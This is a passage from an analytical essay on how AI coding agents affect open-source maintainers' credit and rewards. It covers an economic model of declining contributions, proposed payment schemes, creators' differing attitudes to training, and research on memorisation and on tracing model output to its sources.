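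Koren and colleagues also argue that open source was in short supply to begin with. A developer decides whether to build software by considering her own reward, which is much smaller than the benefit to users. They estimate that development costs about 0.1 per cent of what the software is worth to users. If that is right, credit was always a small reward for very valuable work, and even a modest cut in it could harm the public far more than it harms developers.

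### What the prediction depends on

The 70 per cent fall follows from the assumption that AI-mediated users are worth nothing to a maintainer. The paper offers some support for this, including the case of the web-design toolkit Tailwind, whose documentation lost readers while its downloads rose. But Tailwind sold its products through its documentation, and one such case doesn't show that AI-mediated users bring no reward to any maintainer. A person whose agent installs the date library may still find the author's name when something breaks.

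Koren and colleagues relax the assumption themselves. Let α be the share of a maintainer's reward that doesn't depend on how people use the package, such as a grant. Let ρ be the fraction of the remaining reward that disappears when a user switches to an agent. The reward is then 1 − (1 − α)ρ*v* times its old level. With *v* at 0.7, they find that the reward could fall by only about 11 per cent without reducing the number of developers who build something. If all of the reward depends on use, an AI-mediated user would have to be worth 84 per cent as much to the maintainer as a direct one.

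Keeping users as well off as they were before AI requires a much smaller reward than keeping up the number of developers. By the same formulas, users are no worse off as long as the reward stays above (1 − *v*) to the power σ/θ, which here is 55 per cent of its old level. At that point they would have 27 packages instead of 50, and the improvement in each would make up for the smaller choice. If half of a maintainer's reward came from sources that don't depend on use, and AI-mediated users contributed nothing to the other half, the reward would fall by 35 per cent. There would still be fewer packages and developers than before AI, but users would be about 14 per cent better off.

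Much therefore depends on how far open-source developers work for credit. Many are paid a salary for the work. Koren and colleagues cite a survey estimate that organisations contribute $7.7 billion a year to open source, mostly as their employees' time. A company that pays engineers to improve Linux because its servers run on it has no reason to stop when fewer people read the documentation.

Koren and colleagues think such funding falls well short of what many projects would need. Their main figure is that large enterprises made up more than 69 per cent of the market for open-source services in 2022. That figure describes who buys services, so it gives little help in estimating what share of maintainers' rewards is safe. Salaries may also be less secure than they look, since companies often hire maintainers whose projects are already well known. The author of a small date library probably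 has no employer paying for it.

In *Fueling Open Source with Vibes & Money*, Whitacre (2026) objects to the whole framing. Whitacre, who then worked for the software company Sentry and is involved in two schemes for funding open source, accepts that maintainers who sell through their documentation are in real trouble. But Whitacre sees open source as a way for a community to develop software together, and selling through documentation as just one business that grew up around it and could fail without ending open source. This objection works against the paper's title, *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*, but less well against its model, in which the reward also includes reputation and job prospects, which people who sell nothing may want too.

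The 36 per cent loss for users is less certain than the 70 per cent fall in packages, because it depends on σ. Nobody has estimated σ for open source, so Koren and colleagues borrow a value from a study of how the variety of video games affected demand for consoles. They argue that packages are harder to substitute for one another than games are, so the true loss would be larger. This seems right for a date library and an image library, which do different jobs, but not for two date libraries, which an agent can switch between with almost no effort. If σ were 2.5, with γ raised in step to match the distribution of GitHub stars, packages would still fall by 70 per cent but user value would fall by only 8 per cent. If σ were higher than θ, users would gain. Koren and colleagues assume that it isn't, which is reasonable because two ways of using one package are closer substitutes than two different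 packages.

The model holds the cost of sharing fixed, but AI is probably changing it. In *AI made open source fun again*, Balter (2026) describes a 15-year-old plugin for the publishing software WordPress. Maintaining it had become a chore, but became enjoyable again when agents took over the tedious work and left Balter to review their changes and make the decisions. If the cost of sharing fell by 70 per cent along with the reward, the invented economy would keep its 50 packages. They would come from 150 attempts instead of 500, so they would be about a third worse on average, but users would be as well off as before AI.

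AI can also make more work for maintainers. In *Open Source Maintainership in an LLM world*, Wiles (2026) is enthusiastic about programming with AI but reports that well-meaning people are "drowning the maintainers" of popular projects in machine-written bug reports and proposed changes. Writing a contribution used to take enough effort to deter most bad ones. Both accounts are believable, and they suggest that AI reduces the work of maintaining a quiet project like Balter's but increases it for a popular one.

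The model may be too optimistic because, in it, contact with users is only a reward, and quality is a matter of luck that the developer discovers once. In practice, users improve software by reporting its faults. If the date library misreads dates in Portuguese and every Portuguese user's agent works around the problem without reporting it, the library's author may never learn of it. She would lose information as well as recognition, and the library would be worse for everyone, including people who don't care who wrote it.

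Two further points limit what we can learn about training from the model. The value of 0.7 for *v* is an illustration, and the amount of code that AI writes is a poor guide to the real figure, since a programmer can let an agent write the code and still read a package's documentation. More importantly, *v* measures how people use packages, not which packages a company trained on. Koren and colleagues describe the agent as trained on each package's code and documentation, but their formulas don't depend on that, so keeping a package out of training would not necessarily lower *v*.

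Direct evidence on the zero-reward assumption would be more useful than any of these adjustments. A press article quoted on the discussion site Tildes under the title *Who cleans up after the vibe coding party* reports that Koren's group ran experiments with six coding models, and that packages the models often recommended gained many downloads but not the engagement that sustains maintainers. So far the claim rests only on this article. The January paper contains no such experiment, and Koren and colleagues reissued it in February through the Centre for Economic Policy Research, a network of economists, with the same abstract, which doesn't mention one.

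### Whether money could replace credit

If maintainers work in return for credit, someone else could pay them in money instead. Koren and colleagues propose a "Spotify for open source", in which AI companies would share their subscription revenue with maintainers according to how often agents use each package. The companies already meter their services closely and can see which packages an agent loads. The scheme would push ρ towards zero, the point at which a maintainer loses nothing when a user switches to an agent.

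Counting installed packages has a practical advantage over paying for training data, because nobody has to work out which documents influenced an answer. But if an AI model has learned enough from date libraries to write its own date function, it loads no package and nobody gets paid. The scheme would therefore give nothing to the maintainers whom AI has replaced most completely. The paper's model of open source leaves out this case, since all of its users end up using some package.

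Whitacre once proposed a similar scheme, in which cloud-computing companies would add a line for open source to their invoices, and discussed it with a couple of them. Koren and colleagues write that the infrastructure for such schemes mostly exists and that only "coordination and will" are missing. Whitacre learned from those conversations that coordination and will are hard to get, and he adds that musicians dislike Spotify. Other options include voluntary pledges from companies, an endowment, and public money such as Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund. These don't require anyone to count uses, but somebody has to choose which projects deserve the money and could easily overlook an obscure library whose users never see its name.

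Even a generous payment scheme would replace only part of what authors lose. In the model, money can make up for lost visitors because money, reputation and job prospects are combined into one number. Lerner and Tirole separate these motives more carefully. They note that a programmer who mainly wants her peers' respect may turn down money, and that she may be trying to impress different people from a programmer who wants a job. A monthly payment from an AI company would not show an employer that she is good at her work unless the company published whom it paid and for what.

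Bleasel (2026) argues in *The value of open source* that open-source companies were never selling the code itself, because anyone could already copy it. Customers paid for a hosted version, or valued a community and maintainers who had spent years on the problem. Even so, the scheduling company Cal.com closed its source code in April 2026, amid worries that AI agents could rebuild a product from its public repository. A payment to make up for lost visitors would not help a company that fears being copied.

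Payment can also make creators less visible. Luo, Manzoor and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement*, model a marketplace, such as a stock photography site, that sells the work of two creators alongside the output of an AI trained on both. The platform sets all the prices, and a creator who leaves takes her training data with her. If the platform pays nothing for data, the weaker creator stays only if she sells enough, so the platform keeps the price of creators' work low. If it has to share its AI revenue, that money alone is enough to keep her. The platform can then raise the price of creators' work and steer buyers to the AI, whose price and quality are the same in both cases.

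The shift can be large. Suppose the creators' qualities are 0.6 and 0.8, they receive half of any revenue they share in, taking part costs each of them one twenty-fourth of her quality, and the AI has no quality of its own before training on their work. In the model, paying for data then cuts the weaker creator's share of sales from 10 per cent to zero and the stronger one's from 30 per cent to 5, while the AI's share rises from 60 per cent to 95. The weaker creator's income rises more than sixfold, even though nobody buys her work. Someone who sees credit purely as a wage should consider her better off, but a photographer who wanted people to know her pictures would probably disagree.

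This result doesn't transfer directly to free work. The date library costs nothing, no platform sets its price, and its author can't recall the copies that companies already have. But a similar incentive may still apply. An AI company that needs people to keep writing documentation has some reason to send them readers, though less reason if it pays them instead.

Chaimanowong (2026), in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, models a different arrangement and reaches a more hopeful conclusion. Creators can either make something themselves, at a cost, or post AI output, which is free but which they can't steer towards a particular taste. Without intervention, most post AI output, which leaves far too much content on some subjects and almost none on others. The platform can't tell which posts a person made, but it can pay extra for certain kinds of content. The right payments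 bring back valuable human-made work and raise the platform's profit.

The two models differ in what creators are paid for. In Luo and colleagues' marketplace, a creator gets paid for data she has already supplied, so the platform can keep the data without keeping her audience. In Chaimanowong's model, she gets paid for publishing something that an audience wants and AI supplies badly. A fund that paid maintainers for their past contributions to training sets would resemble the first model, while one that paid them to fix bugs, answer questions and document new releases would be closer to the second.

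## The view that being used matters more than being named

Some creators are glad that AI companies train on their work. Salvatore Sanfilippo created Redis, a database that many websites use for speed. In January 2026 he wrote on his blog, antirez, about AI models having ingested all his code. "I feel great to be part of that," he said, because he saw it as continuing his lifelong effort at "democratizing code, systems, knowledge."

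Sanfilippo expects models to help people write better software faster, and to give small teams a chance against big companies, as open source did in the 1990s. He cites his own work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which wrote a 700-line library for running a certain kind of language model in five minutes. Given his design document, it took about 20 minutes to reproduce changes to Redis that he had made over several weeks. He still loves writing code by hand, and he worries about programmers losing their jobs. But he now wants to write more open source than ever, and to improve projects he had abandoned for lack of time.

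So he does get something back from the models, though not credit. Willison (2026), in *Don't fall into the anti-AI hype*, singled out the passage about training as hopeful and noted that programmers on two discussion sites had argued about the post all day.

### Hansson's reply to Butterick

David Heinemeier Hansson took a similar position in 2022, when he dismissed Butterick's prediction that communities would be starved as zero-sum thinking. He couldn't see why people would stop working on software together because a tool could complete a function for them. He wrote that half the benefit of using open source is a long relationship with other people who keep improving it, and that a one-off piece of code doesn't undermine that. One of his main reasons for sharing his code was to let others remix and reuse it.

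He pointed out that other intermediaries besides AI come between authors and users. Content delivery networks, servers that pass copies of files to web browsers, let a website use a JavaScript library without anyone visiting the library's home page. Bundled packages have the same effect. He asked why, if intermediaries are the problem, people should object only to AI.

The comparison is fair for visitors. But a developer who loads a library from one of these networks has usually chosen it by name, so at least one person knows what it is and can find out who made it. When a model writes the code itself, there may be no such person. Hansson's point about relationships is also weaker now that agents fix bugs and adapt packages without their users talking to anyone.

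### The gift argument

In *The open source gift exchange*, Hansson finds it contradictory to act from altruism and then resent the lack of a particular return. He writes that someone who gives with no strings attached would be "foolish to expect specific reciprocity in return." He thinks developers who want to be paid should say so in a contract, as his own company does with customers who pay $15 to $299 a month.

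Combined with Sanfilippo's reasons, the argument is that the programmer who wrote the date library has no grievance. She published it so that other people could read untidy dates without solving the problem themselves. A model trained on her code, and on a great deal of other code, lets more people do that, including some who wouldn't know how to install a library. She gave the code away, so on this view nobody owes her thanks.

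Training as a whole plausibly spreads ability, but one creator's contribution to the training data is probably so small that it is hard to say what good it has done. Sanfilippo's phrase "part of that" fits this well. He can be proud of a small share in a joint achievement, as one of Wikipedia's many editors can.

The claim about thanks is right about gifts without conditions, but the MIT licence has a condition, and an author doesn't waive it by being generous. The argument also doesn't show that people will keep giving if nobody thanks them. Hansson's own case suggests that they need some return. He and his company are nearly always the first recipients of his code, and he says this "intentionally selfish" motive has kept him sharing for twenty years. A maintainer whose main return was recognition can't continue for the same reason.

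Other authors accept training without necessarily welcoming it. Birchtree's *The public web and consent*, a blogger's account, treats publishing on the open web as permission for others to do what they want with the writing, including things the blogger doesn't like. Coker (2024), in *ML Training License*, allows training on the one condition that his work be a tiny part of the data by any measure. He doesn't want anyone to build a programming model whose only C code is his, or a "Russell-simulator" trained on his writing alone. His condition is almost the opposite of attribution, because it requires his work to disappear into a huge dataset, which an author who wants her name kept may resent.

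### Writing for AI readers

A few writers now publish partly to get into the training data. Goedecke, who blogs about working as an engineer in large technology companies, explains in *Writing for AIs is a good way to reach more humans* that he writes to spread particular ideas. He lets anyone who asks translate and republish his posts, and he would be "just as happy" if people learned the ideas from a language model. He recommends writing more and avoiding paywalls, but not changing one's style. He says this is bad advice for anyone who sells their writing, since few people will pay for something if ChatGPT can give them a fair imitation.

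kody-w (2026), in *Public Blog Posts Are Training Data*, tries to put numbers on the reach. A post with 10,000 readers might influence 10,000 developers over five years, while one that a company trains on would influence every developer who uses the model. This is far too generous, because the post is one of a great many texts on its subject and most users will never ask about it. Still, the effect wouldn't have to be large to matter. If the post changed one relevant answer in a thousand, and developers asked ten million relevant questions, it would change 10,000 answers, as many as it had readers. kody-w has no measurement showing that a single post changes even that many.

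Some writers have a more selfish version of this reason. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *You Should Write More Online*, says that he would pay to have his website in training data. He uploads source code with a lot of explanation so that models will become more useful to him. The economist Tyler Cowen shared this with his readers in Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Gwern, why should you write?* (2024). In *If You Are Reading This, AI, Please Be Kind*, Cowen (2025) urged other writers to think of AIs as part of their audience, so that they could teach the models things. He argued that even a slight effect on models' answers would increase a writer's influence, because more and more people will get their information from models.

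But Cowen and Gwern want recognition from a new audience as well as influence. Cowen suggests convincing the models "that you are important", and thinks that writing for them is probably a writer's best chance of "intellectual immortality". He has blogged about his life between the ages of four and seven so that future AIs can write a good biography of him, according to a New Yorker essay excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Joshua Rothman on the future of reading* (2025). Gwern thinks that by writing under a stable pen name you may be "writing yourself into the future", and reports that current models sometimes adopt a mentor character called "Gwern". Both men are therefore poor examples of people who don't mind going unnamed, and Goedecke is a better one.

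The influence may not last, either. In Astral Codex Ten's *Writing For The AIs*, Scott Alexander says that GPT sometimes refers him to his own old posts when he asks about a subject, and that he would be pleased if it sent the next thousand curious people there too. He expects this to last only a few years, until models can review the evidence as well as he can. He is more doubtful that an essay can change what models believe. He thinks companies will probably train their models to be neutral on sensitive subjects such as religion, and that if they don't, one essay will be a tiny share of the text the models learn from. The American Scholar's *Baby Shoggoth Is Listening* leaves open whether early influence grows from one generation of models to the next or gets diluted.

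### Authors who shared for other reasons

How far this view applies to an author depends on why she shared her work. In an October 2026 essay on the value of open source, Bleasel describes three kinds of people who release code: those who want to build a company or a product, those who want to look like contributors, and those who want to make other developers' lives easier and "expect nothing back". Surveys are needed to establish how common each motive is. The gift argument clearly suits people who only want to help, but not those who want to look like contributors, because they get no recognition when a model uses their code without naming them.

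This view fits some businesses well. Bleasel reports that AI tools create more than 60 per cent of the new databases at Supabase, an open-source database company that also sells hosting. An agent that picks Supabase can bring in a paying customer even if no person has read the documentation, so being used is worth more to the company than being named. Supabase is also a counterexample to the assumption in Koren and colleagues' model that maintainers gain nothing from people who use their software through AI.

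Other rewards depend on the name, since a company can hire a creator only if it knows who they are. Anthropic bought Bun, a free JavaScript tool that made no revenue, and OpenAI announced a deal to buy Astral, which makes free tools for Python programmers. Either company could have copied the code for free, so Bleasel concludes that they were paying for the people.

Many authors have several motives at once. Justine Tunney left her job at Google in 2018 to write open-source software, which she published under the permissive ISC licence. She likes working in a gift economy, but in *AI Training Shouldn't Erase Authorship*, Tunney (2024) says that her reward is respect, because people see her name at the top of a source file and remember that she helped them. When she asked Claude what sort of code she had written, it couldn't answer, though it did have information about a protest she had attended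 13 years earlier. Tunney doesn't ask companies to stop training on her code, but she wants Claude "to know and remember that I helped it."

Hansson might answer that she should have stated her terms. She did, because the ISC licence, as she points out, requires people to keep the copyright notice. She chose a licence that gives away almost everything else, but she never meant to give away the credit. An AI company can't tell from a permissive licence whether the author expected nothing in return.

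Tunney has another reason for keeping names that has little to do with her own reward. She isn't sure she would have taken up programming as a child without role models such as Linus Torvalds, who created Linux. If other people start the same way, newcomers lose role models when names disappear, even if the authors don't mind.

Sanfilippo's history of software supports this, perhaps unintentionally. In a later post on antirez defending people who use AI to rewrite existing programs, he recalls that Richard Stallman's GNU project rebuilt the tools of the Unix operating system and that Torvalds wrote Linux after studying a smaller system called Minix. Minix's author, Andrew Tanenbaum, argued with Torvalds about the design but didn't accuse him of copying. These examples show how much programmers gain from building on each other's work, but the authors didn't go unnamed, since Sanfilippo can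 still say who built on whom.

A recent rewrite went less smoothly. Bleasel reports that in March 2026 the maintainer of chardet, a library that detects a text file's encoding, rewrote it with Claude and moved it from a copyleft licence to the MIT licence. Mark Pilgrim, who wrote the original, said this was not a "clean-room" version, meaning one made without access to the old code. Richard Fontana, an open-source lawyer, saw no basis for keeping the old licence. No court has ruled on the question. Sanfilippo thinks clean rooms only make a lawsuit easier to win, and that a rewrite is fair as long as it doesn't copy the code. He adds that a good citizen who replicates someone's work should also try to improve on it.

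### Whether only famous people can afford this view

The best-known supporters of this view already have plenty of recognition. Hansson says he has "a business, a career, and a fortune", and Sanfilippo's January post has had more than 560,000 views. They may be sincere, but neither can tell us much about what an unknown programmer would be willing to give up.

Some less famous people agree with them. Brown, who makes accessibility tools for people with visual problems like his own, wants anybody to be able to use his public code and essays if they are useful. He doesn't much mind if they reach users partly through large for-profit companies, though he doesn't extend this to private data such as his email. A tool that helps someone read a screen is just as helpful if they don't know that Brown wrote it.

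Fame also affects how much influence an author has on models. A contribution to Daily Nous' *Influential Ideas in an AI Era* (2026), a discussion among philosophers, argues that Cowen affects what models say because so many people cite and debate him, and that his own text is a small part of the data. Goedecke agrees that models learn more from the discussion of a popular post than from the post itself. He thinks GPT-5 readily uses "glue work", a term for under-rewarded coordination that the engineer Tanya Reilly popularised, because people have discussed it so widely. So a little-known author who writes for AI will probably get little influence as well as no credit. That needn't trouble Brown, who wants neither, but it makes Goedecke's strategy a poor substitute for having readers when an author is starting out.

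### Who controls the models

Sanfilippo says models spread ability, but they can do so only if people can get them. He fears centralisation and thinks AI is "far too important to be in the hands of a few companies." He takes some comfort from open models, especially Chinese ones, which anyone can download and which were competing with the leading companies' systems when he wrote. By December 2026 the best of them were still only some months behind. He doesn't think the leading systems rely on any secret that other teams couldn't work out, but he doesn't assume this will always be true.

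The programmer Hong Minhee shares his enthusiasm for training but objects to what companies do with the result. In *Histomat of F/OSS* (2026), Hong complains of "the enclosure of the commons", in which many people contribute code and a few corporations own the models. Hong wants to extend copyleft to training, and calls this a possible "GPL moment for AI". One person who replied to Hong was less worried about AI scrapers and said that makers of closed software had always used copyleft code and no longer had to hide it.

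Attribution wouldn't settle Hong's complaint, but an open model might, even if it named nobody.

### A gift or a relationship

Lefkowitz (2026), in *Who Is Open Source About?*, doesn't accept that open source is a one-way gift. He is answering a well-known essay in which Rich Hickey told users that maintainers had given them something and that they had no right to complain. Lefkowitz asks why Hickey would publish the code at all if his income came from consulting clients.

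He answers that maintainers gain influence as well as reputation. If everyone adopts a programmer's tool, she can take her expertise from job to job, and her employer can hire people who already know its systems. Maintainers also get bug reports and sometimes new co-developers, from whom they learn. In his view, publishing code begins a long and mostly unspoken relationship with the people who use it.

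AI may affect these returns differently. An author's influence may survive even if users never learn her name or report a bug to her, and it could grow if a million people learn from models to handle dates the way her library does. Lefkowitz's description also fits some projects better than others. A studio that releases the code of an old game and never touches it again has little ongoing relationship with anyone, so "gift" seems the right word. It suits a library less well if the author has answered questions about it for ten years.

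Hansson and Lefkowitz agree that the terms of the exchange are too vague. Hansson wants both sides to expect less of each other. Lefkowitz wants people to spell out what they owe one another and to face some social consequence for ignoring those obligations, though he isn't yet sure what it should be. If the date library's author takes Hansson's advice, she has nothing to ask of an AI company, but if she agrees with Lefkowitz, she can ask what the company gives back to the people whose code it used. Tunney asks only that a model be able to identify whose work it learned from, and she believes that AI could make attribution work better than it ever has.

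## Can an AI model's output be traced to the people it learned from?

Tunney would like a model to be able to identify whose code it learned from. How close a company could come to that depends on how the model produced its answer. For example, a model asked for a function that reads untidy dates might reproduce a date library's code almost word for word, look up the library's documentation and work from that, or write new code using patterns learned from thousands of projects.

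Companies can usually find the source of a long passage that a model has copied, or of a page that their system fetched, so if they don't name the creator, that is mostly their choice. But when a model writes new code that draws on thousands of projects, nobody can reliably tell whose work mattered, and there may be no single person to credit.

### How often models copy

In an early study, GitHub (2021) counted how often Copilot reproduced code from its training data during a trial with nearly 300 employees. Of Copilot's 453,780 Python suggestions, 473 matched the training code for at least 60 words and symbols in a row, or about six lines. Albert Ziegler, who ran the study, excluded repeated suggestions, stock lists such as the prime numbers, and code that nearly everyone writes the same way. He counted the remaining 41 as recitations, about one for every ten weeks of one person's use.

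All 41 passages that Copilot repeated appeared in at least ten public files, and 35 of them appeared in more than a hundred. Copilot was mostly repeating code that programmers had already copied from one another, so someone who wrote a little-known library seemed to have little reason to worry that Copilot would repeat their code.

Some recent models copy far more when asked for a program that already exists. In *E2E-SWE*, Ding, Bi and colleagues (2026) had 13 leading models build 186 programs, without internet access, from written descriptions of real GitHub projects, half of which had fewer than 800 stars. The researchers then measured the share of each model's code that consisted of 12-token sequences from the original. That share was above half on 30 tasks for Claude Fable 5, 25 for Claude Opus 5 and 24 for Claude Opus 4.8, and each of these models went above 97 per cent at least once.

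Eight of the other models, including all three from OpenAI, never reached half. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never exceeded 15 per cent overlap, yet it completed 61 per cent of the tasks, compared with 68 per cent for the best Claude model. So a model can program nearly as well without reproducing whole projects. Ding and colleagues don't explain the difference, but it suggests that heavy copying depends on how a company builds its models and isn't an inevitable result of training on code.

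People also ask AI models to write single functions. In *On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses When Reusing Code*, Colombo, Mariani and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the opening line and description of 6,917 Java functions from popular copyleft projects, and asked it to write each function five times. A plagiarism detector scored the results from 0 to 1. The average score was above 0.7 for 1.48 per cent of the functions, and at least one of the five attempts scored above 0.7 for 3.35 per cent.

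These figures rose to 9.73 and 19.50 per cent when the request included the code surrounding the function. Colombo and colleagues take this as a warning that accepting one copied function makes further copying more likely. That could happen, but a programmer whose file already matches the original so closely may well be working on the original project, and would then know whose code it is. High scores also don't always mean copying. One of the closest matches in the study solves a popular exercise from the practice site HackerRank, and the exercise requires the error message that both versions print.

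Resemblance alone can't show that a model wrote something because it had trained on it. To measure the effect of training, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues compared versions of four open models from before and after training on a particular body of code in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026). They picked functions with distinctive logic and asked both versions to complete them. In one test on Python code, the later version produced near-copies of 1.6 per cent of the functions, but the earlier version also produced near-copies of 1.2 per cent. The earlier version may have seen similar code elsewhere, or the code may have been easy to predict. Across all the tests, the later version produced near-copies that the earlier one didn't for only 0.3 to 1.0 per cent of functions.

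Copying from books varies even more. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to get four commercial models to reproduce eleven copyrighted books, most of which an earlier study had found in another model. Most attempts recovered 10 per cent of a book or less, but they got 95.8 per cent of the first Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 per cent from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4 per cent from GPT-4.1.

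Tests that look only for exact copies miss passages that a model reproduces with small changes. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) gives an example in which a model had no measurable chance of reproducing a passage exactly, but an 86 per cent chance of reproducing it with at most five small changes. Larger models also copied more than smaller ones.

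Readers will usually recognise a page of Harry Potter in a model's output, but they won't recognise six lines of code from a date library, so they need a tool to identify the source.

### Finding the source of a copy

In 2021, Copilot reproduced the fast inverse square root, about 20 lines of source code from *Quake III Arena*, a shooting game whose makers had released the code under the GPL. The source is easy to find because GitHub hosts the game's code and many modified versions of it, and Copilot even repeated the swearing in the comments. But a reader of TechnoLlama, the blog of the lawyer Andres Guadamuz, pointed out that the game only popularised the method. Text-matching software can find the game and its licence, but someone who knows the method's history is needed to credit its inventor.

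After Ziegler's study, GitHub planned to show users where a copied suggestion came from. It started in June 2022 with a filter that blocked suggestions matching at least 150 characters of public code, according to GitHub's *Preview* (2022). The filter prevents some copying but doesn't credit anyone. In August 2023 GitHub (2023) announced a trial feature that listed the repositories where the matching code appeared and their licences, and later made it generally available.

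Copilot's matching feature compares a suggestion and the code around it, about 150 characters, with an index of all public repositories on GitHub. If it finds a match, it records the address of the file and any licence it can identify. GitHub gives the example of FizzBuzz, a beginner's exercise, where the same few lines match one file under the GPL and another with no identifiable licence. Neither author is likely to have written those lines first, and the developer has to decide whether to credit anyone.

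GitHub's check is practical because it only compares texts, so GitHub doesn't have to work out what the model learned from whom. But it doesn't cover suggestions that the user has altered, code in private repositories or code on other sites, and GitHub updates the index only every few months. It finds matches for less than one per cent of suggestions.

Even when Copilot finds the source, the user may not see it, because in some editors it appears only in a log file. Copilot's coding agent also puts its matches in a log and can't block them, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026). Someone who hands over a whole task may never read that log, in which case the author's attribution goes unseen.

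Small changes also defeat simple matching. If a model renames the date library's variables, the longest exact match may be only a few words. Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues built a search tool for this problem in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026). They tested it on fragments from a collection of 100,000 pieces of code, after replacing some of the names in half of the tests. A search scored 1 if the true source came first, 1/2 if it came second, and so on. The tool averaged 0.35 for fragments of 15 tokens, 0.69 for 30 tokens (about four lines) and 0.90 for 60 tokens (six or seven lines). OLMoTrace, an exact-match tool, scored 0.44 on 60-token fragments with changed names.

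These fragments came directly from the collection, not from a model, and real training sets can be thousands of times larger, so the results would probably be worse in practice. The tool also needs access to the training data, which most AI companies don't share.

A model can also keep a function's logic and rewrite everything else. Meeus and colleagues tested for this by having coding agents run the original function and the model's version on about ten inputs each. For 0.3 to 3.4 per cent of functions, the model version trained on the code matched the original's behaviour at least 80 per cent of the time, the earlier version didn't, and the text was too different for ordinary matching to detect the similarity. Text comparison missed more than 90 per cent of the functions this test identified.

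Gurioli and colleagues leave rewritten functions out of their work because they see no way to define a single true source for them. A rewritten function may rework one source or generalise from many.

### How systems link to pages they fetch

Naming a source is much easier when the system has just looked it up. According to Creative Commons, Claude's system splits the pages it has fetched into short passages and gives each one an ID. When Claude makes a claim, it can add the ID of a passage that supports it, and the software turns the ID into a link. For example, a sentence about spring tides might carry the number 7, which links to the writer's article that passage 7 came from.

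An optional feature pastes in the exact words of the passage, so the quotation always matches. Models from Pleias, a company that trains small open models on freely licensed and public domain text, write out the quotation themselves, which is more flexible but may produce misquotations. Most systems are less thorough than either, and their links often omit the title, author, source or licence, all of which Creative Commons recommends including.

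In *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025) found no valid link in 4,170 of 13,929 answers from search-enabled AI models, just under 30 per cent. Creative Commons cites this AI Disclosures Project study but reports the figure as more than 30 per cent. The answers came from 11 models in March and April 2025, on LMArena, a site where people put a question to two models and compare the answers. The researchers compared the pages in each system's search log with the links in its answer.

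| | OpenAI GPT-4o | Google Gemini | Perplexity Sonar | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 5,272 | 2,394 | 6,263 | 13,929 |
| No link in the answer | 25% | 92% | 11% | 30% |
| No pages in the search log | 24% | 34% | 2% | 16% |
| Pages in the log but no link | 1% | 58% | 9% | 14% |

The last row follows from the two above it, because a link counted only if its page was in the log. So about half of the answers without links came from systems that had recorded no search. If those logs were complete, the model was answering from its training and had no page to link to. In the other half, the system had pages in its log but linked to none of them. Gemini gave more than two-thirds of those answers.

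Strauss and colleagues conclude that such gaps result from design choices, and their comparisons support this. Systems added between 0.19 and 0.45 links for each extra page they read, depending on the model. This rate varied more among models from the same company than between companies. Perplexity's models covered the whole range, so those that added fewer links could have added more.

The individual figures are less reliable. OpenAI's logs seem to leave out pages that the model read but didn't cite, which would make its record look better than it was. The study also assumes that every logged page helped with the answer, and it doesn't test whether the links supported the claims. All 11 models have successors, so today's rates could be quite different.

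### When an answer comes from training alone

A model that answers from its training has no source link to provide. Researchers in training-data attribution try to identify the documents an answer depends on. For example, if a model writes a function for handling dates, they could in principle train the model once with a particular date library and once without it, then compare how likely each version is to write the same function. If the function becomes much less likely without the library, the library's author deserves credit.

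Nobody can repeat this for every document, since even one openly documented model, OLMo-2-32B, trained on 3.2 billion of them. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining:

rise in penalty if the document is left out ≈ (1/*n*) × (slope for the answer) · *H*⁻¹ · (slope for the document)

The penalty is the quantity that training reduces, measured here on the model's answer, and *n* is the number of training documents. Each slope lists how the penalty on its text changes as each weight changes. *H* describes how the slopes change as the weights change. Roughly, a document gets a high score if learning it would push the weights in the same direction as learning the answer.

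For a model with 32 billion weights, *H* has about 10²¹ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. They also need a slope for every document they want to score. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) say in *OLMoTrace* that the method works on a small scale but is intractable for trillions of tokens. The formula also assumes that training has settled at a point where small changes have predictable effects. Companies usually stop training large models before they reach that point, so the estimates can be wrong even with plenty of computing power.

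Leaving documents out also has a problem with duplicates. Suppose two websites carry identical copies of the date library. Removing either one changes nothing, because the model still learns from the other, so both score zero even if the model learned the function entirely from them. Shapley values, a method from game theory, avoid this by averaging what each document contributes when the documents are added one at a time in every possible order. Each copy then gets half the credit, or a hundredth if there are a hundred copies. But with billions of documents, there are far too many orders to calculate. Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026) mention both approaches in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* and consider the problem largely unsolved.

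OLMoTrace, from the Allen Institute for AI, avoids these calculations by searching for matching text. Liu and colleagues sorted the full training data of the institute's OLMo models so that a computer can look up any phrase quickly, like a word in a dictionary. OLMoTrace finds the longest stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the training data, keeps the most unusual ones, and shows up to ten documents for each. This takes about four and a half seconds on one machine without specialised AI chips. For documents from the web, the user can usually find the original page's address.

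Liu and colleagues warn that the documents OLMoTrace finds are neither causes of the answer nor citations for it. When an OLMo model said that Seattle's Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, OLMoTrace found ten documents with the same words. The model could have learned the fact from any or all of them, or from pages that worded it differently. A match can also be a coincidence. In Meeus and colleagues' experiment, the earlier version of the model produced most of the near-copies too. And a document can influence an answer without sharing a phrase with it.

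Many of the matches aren't closely related to the answer. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the documents' relevance from 0 to 3, the top document for each answer averaged 1.82.

### When credit is too thin

Even if researchers solved all these problems and could measure each document's share exactly, an ordinary answer about dates might depend on a million documents, with the date library supplying only a few millionths. A company could still pay each author by adding up these tiny shares over billions of answers. But nobody would read a list of a million names, or think better of a programmer for such a small contribution.

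Wührl and colleagues likewise think a blanket licence might satisfy some creators who want money, but not those who want to establish themselves as experts.

Some shares would be larger. If few other documents explain the date library's method for telling 3 April from 4 March, an answer that uses this method could depend heavily on that library. A useful system could therefore ignore millions of tiny contributions and name only the few large ones, but it would need reliable estimates to find them.

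### How much of the gap is a choice

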